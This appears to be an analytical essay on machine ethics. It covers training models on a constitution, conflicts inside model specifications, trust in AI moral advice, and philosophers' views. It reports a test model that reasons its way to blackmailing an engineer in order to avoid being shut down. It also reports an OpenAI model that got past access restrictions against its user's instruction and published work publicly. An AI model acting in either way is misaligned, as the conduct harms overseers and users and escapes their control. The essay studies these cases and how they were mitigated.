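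The model already reasoned about its choices before it was trained on the advice examples. In one sample from before that training, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that an engineer is about to wipe it. It acknowledges that using the engineer's affair against him could count as blackmail, then decides that its goal and the high stakes justify doing so. After the training, a model goes through five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative, and accepts the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. Both models wrote out something that looks like moral deliberation, but the training changed which considerations determined the choice.

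Training a model on situations close to the test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained this way still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, as did Opus 4.5, so they had evidently learned about a character without fully adopting its views.

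Some of the improvements had little to do with moral reasons. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises also reduced misconduct faster, even though the model never needed the tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct arose largely because safety training consisted of conversations and didn't cover situations where the model acts by itself.

All these results are self-reported. Anthropic wrote the constitution, trained the models, generated the examples with its own models and designed the tests. OpenAI likewise measures its own compliance with the Model Spec. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on these tests does not guarantee that it is safe in other situations, and that other companies might get different results from the same methods.

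### When the document conflicts with itself

Teaching a model to follow a document does not help if the document gives no consistent answer. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. They put these to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. One request was about whether an internet company should charge customers in poor rural areas less than those in wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

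Other language models scored each answer from 6 (strongly favoured a value) to 0 (strongly opposed it). At least two of the 12 models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, some models favoured the value while others opposed it. These numbers do not measure how often specifications fail in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be hard, and the four companies do not train their models on the same document.

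Zhang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own Model Spec. Cases in which all five violated the Spec were 5 to 13 times as common among requests that had caused strong disagreement. Some of these requests exposed contradictions in the Spec. If someone asks for risky information that might have a legitimate research use, the principle of assuming good intentions favours answering, while the safety rules favour refusing. The models seemed to take arbitrary positions in such conflicts.

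A norm checker could report that two norms conflict and that neither is ranked above the other, but a language model simply answers. Its developers may not notice the missing ranking until they compare many answers.

Zhang and colleagues also asked three models to judge whether answers complied with the Model Spec. Agreement among the judges was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, they judged an answer that pushed back on a user's request. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it because, under the Model Spec, the model should act like a conscientious employee. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because the user had only asked for changes to text they had supplied, which the Model Spec allows. Both judges relied on real provisions but disagreed about how they applied.

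This disagreement also makes the comparison of OpenAI's models less certain, because it depends on judging what counts as a violation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other possible biases. Their list of values came from conversations with Claude, Claude models did most of the scoring, and differences between models may have causes other than gaps in a document. OpenAI revises the Model Spec regularly, so it may have since closed some of the gaps.

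### A clear rule that a model broke

An AI system can break a clear rule. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on difficult problems by itself for long periods. While taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, got past restrictions meant to prevent outside access, and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

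Seeing what the model should have done doesn't require a moral theory. "Post only to Slack" implies "do not post to GitHub" in a single step, if the user's instruction outranks the contest's. A derivability check with that ranking would have forbidden the submission. But something would still have had to enforce that verdict, and here the enforcement failed. An outside guard like the one in GRACE would also have to be secure against the system it guards.

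It is unclear why the model disregarded its instructions. It may have given the contest's rules too much weight or failed to retain what the user had said. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well over long tasks, and that training a model to retain them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. Neither better moral reasoning nor a better rule would help a model that has not retained its instructions.

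OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that can stop the work and alert the user. OpenAI has the monitor review the whole sequence of steps because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved.

This is awkward for norm checkers that examine one action at a time. Designers could write a norm about sequences of actions, but the system would then have to work out what a long sequence is leading to, which is usually harder than recognising a public post.

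When OpenAI replayed a few of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, so they show only roughly how well the safeguards would have worked the first time. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July 2026, after several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no further serious attempts to get round the safeguards.

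## Surveys of the public and of philosophers

A home-care assistant can help only patients who are willing to have it in the house. Patients may react differently to an assistant that adds up harms than to one that follows a rule, and psychologists have tested reactions of this kind. Surveys of philosophers can show whether ethicists agree on a theory that designers could build into the assistant.

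### Trust in utilitarian advisors

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four experiments with a total of 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, 1,008 people read dilemmas in which someone could kill one person to save several, and then read a recommendation from an advisor described as either a human expert or an AI. Utilitarian advisors recommended the killing for "the greater good", and the others opposed it because of a duty not to kill. Participants rated each advisor's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

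Participants trusted the AI less than the human, even when both gave the same advice. They trusted utilitarian advisors less when one person's death was the means of saving the others, for example when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers will not find the people hiding with it, but more when the death was a side effect, for example when someone diverts poisonous gas away from several people and towards one.

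Much of this was simple agreement. About 70% of the participants favoured the sacrifice themselves in the side-effect cases, compared with 42% in the others. After adjusting for agreement, Myers and Everett found that people still trusted the non-utilitarian advisors slightly more in both kinds of case. The coefficient for the type of advice was about 0.09, while the coefficients for agreement were 0.48 and 0.58. (In planning the experiment, they counted 0.3 as a small to medium effect.)

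The second experiment, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas in which nobody has to kill anyone. In one, a woman has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is housebound after an operation and feels lonely. Across all the dilemmas, participants again trusted the AI less than the human (a coefficient of 0.29) and utilitarian advisors less than the others (0.42). In the charity dilemmas, Myers and Everett report that the type of advice no longer mattered once they had adjusted for agreement. (The published test statistic for this result does not fit its p-value, so it is less certain than the others.)

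The case of the refused tablet is more like the charity dilemmas than the crying baby dilemma, since nobody proposes to kill the patient for someone else's benefit. Patients might therefore care mainly about whether they agree with what the assistant does. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* quotes Everett saying that trust also depends on whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses. His results support this, but the kind of reasoning seems to matter much less than the answer.

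Participants who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with their adviser again than participants who agreed with a human's advice.

### What people expect of machines

People also expect machines to be utilitarian. In the second experiment, non-utilitarian advice surprised participants more when it came from an AI, and utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from a human. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites three studies (Malle and colleagues; Chu and Liu; Bodenschatz and Uhl) in which people found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human. Myers and Everett add that participants in Malle and colleagues' study blamed a machine less than a person for such a choice.

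These findings do not show that people want utilitarian machines. People can blame a machine less than a person for an act without wanting machines to do it. The findings are also compatible with the lower trust in AI, because people can distrust a machine in general and still judge it more leniently on this point. In the second experiment, after the adjustment for agreement, advising someone to kill for the greater good reduced trust in human advisors more than it reduced trust in AI advisors.

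The expectation may also be wrong about many real systems. For example, most of the language models tested in CORDA usually would not push a man off a footbridge to save five people. However, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

### Advisors who never change their minds

The last of Myers and Everett's experiments comes closest to comparing a fixed rule with case-by-case judgement. An armed man has planted explosives in an office and will call off the explosion if James kills one of his colleagues. The researchers varied the case in two ways, by replacing James with a woman named Julie and by raising the number of people she or he could save from five to about 1,000. The 377 participants compared four advisors:

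| Advice to kill one person | James, to save 5 | Julie, to save 5 | James, to save 1,000 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always against | No | No | No | Highest |
| Always in favour | Yes | Yes | Yes | In between |
| Depends on the number saved | No | No | Yes | In between |
| Depends on who has to kill | No | Yes | No | Lowest |

The advisor who always opposed killing behaved like a norm checker with one absolute prohibition. People trusted this advisor more than the one who considered how many lives were at stake, although they agreed with the two about equally. They trusted the erratic advisor least, which suggests they may also distrust language models whose verdicts change when someone rewords the case.

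Consistency seems to have helped advisors earn trust mainly when they consistently refused to kill. The advisor who always favoured killing did not score significantly differently from the one who responded to the numbers, so Myers and Everett go a little too far in concluding that people trust consistent advisors more than advisors who change their minds for good reasons.

The participants also rated patterns of advice, not how the advisors reached it. They gave their trust ratings before learning that any advisor might be an AI. A program that adds up harms would give the same advice as the absolute prohibition on killing if its designers gave killing enough weight, and these participants would presumably have trusted it just as much.

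Myers and Everett describe a 2016 study of human advisors in which people preferred someone who respected other people's wishes, even if this meant breaking a moral norm, to someone who followed rules even when the results were harmful. In the same line of research, people distrusted a utilitarian less if he said the decision had been very difficult. An AI assistant could easily learn to say this whether or not the decision was difficult for it.

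### Rating advice without knowing its source

People rate machine advice much more highly when they don't know where it comes from. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans. According to *The Psychologist*, they tended to rate the AI's answers as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than the humans'.

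The human answers came from university undergraduates, so the comparison was not very demanding. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to writing style.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT models with an expert as well as with ordinary people, in two studies described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first, 501 people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Scientific American quotes the cognitive scientist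 Gary Marcus, who urges caution about such results because the column's questions are so difficult.

GPT-4o's training data may have included some of these columns. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) by using 20 of the column's dilemmas that appeared after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that its advice would sound like his. In a pilot study, 187 laypeople, business students and ethics experts rated the two sources' advice as almost equally useful (d = 0.08, 95% CI −0.16 to 0.30). When participants had to choose between two pieces of advice, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it at a similar rate, but only 11 experts did this task.

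In the main study, 642 people considered the same dilemmas. One group chose whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI, without seeing any advice, and picked the AI 27.4% of the time. A group that read both pieces of advice with their sources named preferred the AI's 46.8% of the time. Without the names, this rose to 53.7%.

The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because the question changed too. The first group chose a source, while the others judged which advice was more useful. Naming the sources changed the result by about seven percentage points, which is easier to interpret because the advice and the question stayed the same.

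Raters saw only one answer from the model to each dilemma, so high ratings do not rule out the facsimile problem, in which a model only imitates moral reasoning.

### Giving a reason or citing a rule

None of these experiments compared trust in a system that explains its moral reasons with trust in one that cites the rule it followed. Myers and Everett's advisors all justified their advice with one sentence appealing to a principle. The non-utilitarian advisors cited something close to a rule, but they also gave different advice from the utilitarian ones, so any difference in trust could be due to the justification, the advice, or both.

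A better test would keep the verdict the same and vary only the explanation. Suppose the assistant calls the doctor after the patient refuses her tablet. Half the participants could read that it called because the risk of serious illness from missing this drug outweighed her wish for privacy. The others could read that it called because the clinic's rules require a call when the risk of serious harm is at least 10%. The researchers could then include some clearly mistaken calls to find out which explanation makes people better at noticing them.

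Meincke and colleagues suggest that language models may earn trust by explaining their reasoning in ordinary language. But in four of their dilemmas, participants liked the AI less after reading its advice. These dilemmas, such as whether to move someone's unattended things on a beach, seemed less emotional than the rest, and Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The stakes may also matter. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people responded better to a warm chatbot in minor cases and to a competent one in serious cases. One of the researchers suggests that people may want clear explanations when the stakes are high.

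People could also trust either kind of explanation more than they should, because the reasons or rule it contains may not be what led the language model to its answer.

### Trusted systems and safe ones

A hospital that chose the assistant its patients trusted most might end up with one that never calls the doctor, and some patients would become seriously ill as a result. Myers and Everett warn that developers could avoid utilitarian advice because people dislike it, even in cases where it is right, but their participants' ratings cannot be used to identify those cases.

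Acceptance still matters somewhat for safety, because an assistant cannot protect patients who switch it off. But it is unclear how well the ratings predict whether patients would do so. Participants judged imaginary advisors in an online survey, and even the AI advisors tended to score above the midpoint of the trust scale. Myers and Everett also mention an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which advice about pushing a man off a footbridge influenced people's judgements equally whether they knew it came from ChatGPT or thought it came from a human. So people may follow a machine's advice even if they say they trust machines less.

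### What philosophers accept

Whether there is a settled theory to build in is partly a question about experts. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, analyse, 1,785 English-speaking philosophers gave their views on up to 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for the 1,741 who answered the question about ethical theories:

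| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |

Respondents could choose several theories, so it is a coincidence that the first column adds up to about 100%. About a third did not choose exactly one of the three. No theory comes close to a majority, and whether deontology or consequentialism ranks higher depends on how one counts.

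A survey cannot show which theory is true, but division among experts is a good reason for a designer not to be confident in any one theory. In an automated parliament like the one Ouwerx and colleagues propose, a designer could weight each theory by the share of experts who favor it. Any two theories together would then outweigh the third, so the result would depend on which theories agreed in a given case.

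Philosophers agree more about some cases than about theories. In the standard trolley problem, 63% would divert the trolley towards one person to save five, and 13% would not. In the footbridge case, 56% would not push the man and 22% would. This agreement does not provide a rule, however. The doctrine of double effect fits both majority answers, but it failed in Dennis and Fisher's smart home example.

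Philosophers also disagree about whether morality can be put into general principles. Of the 984 who answered this question, 55% leaned towards generalism, the view that it can, and 34% towards particularism, the opposing view associated with Dancy.

The survey's question about moral motivation also bears on the strong derivability claim. Internalists hold, roughly, that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Externalists think that someone could make the judgement and not care. In the survey, 41% favoured internalism and 39% favoured externalism. Kornai's hope that a machine would obey Gewirth's principle after proving it is therefore controversial even among people who might accept the proof.

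Philosophers were less divided about the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following instructions for manipulating the symbols. Asked whether the system understands Chinese, 67% of 1,031 respondents leaned towards no and 18% towards yes. The same doubt about understanding would apply to a norm checker handling the word "forbidden" and to a program calculating the greatest good. The survey predates ChatGPT, and philosophers who have since used language models may answer differently.
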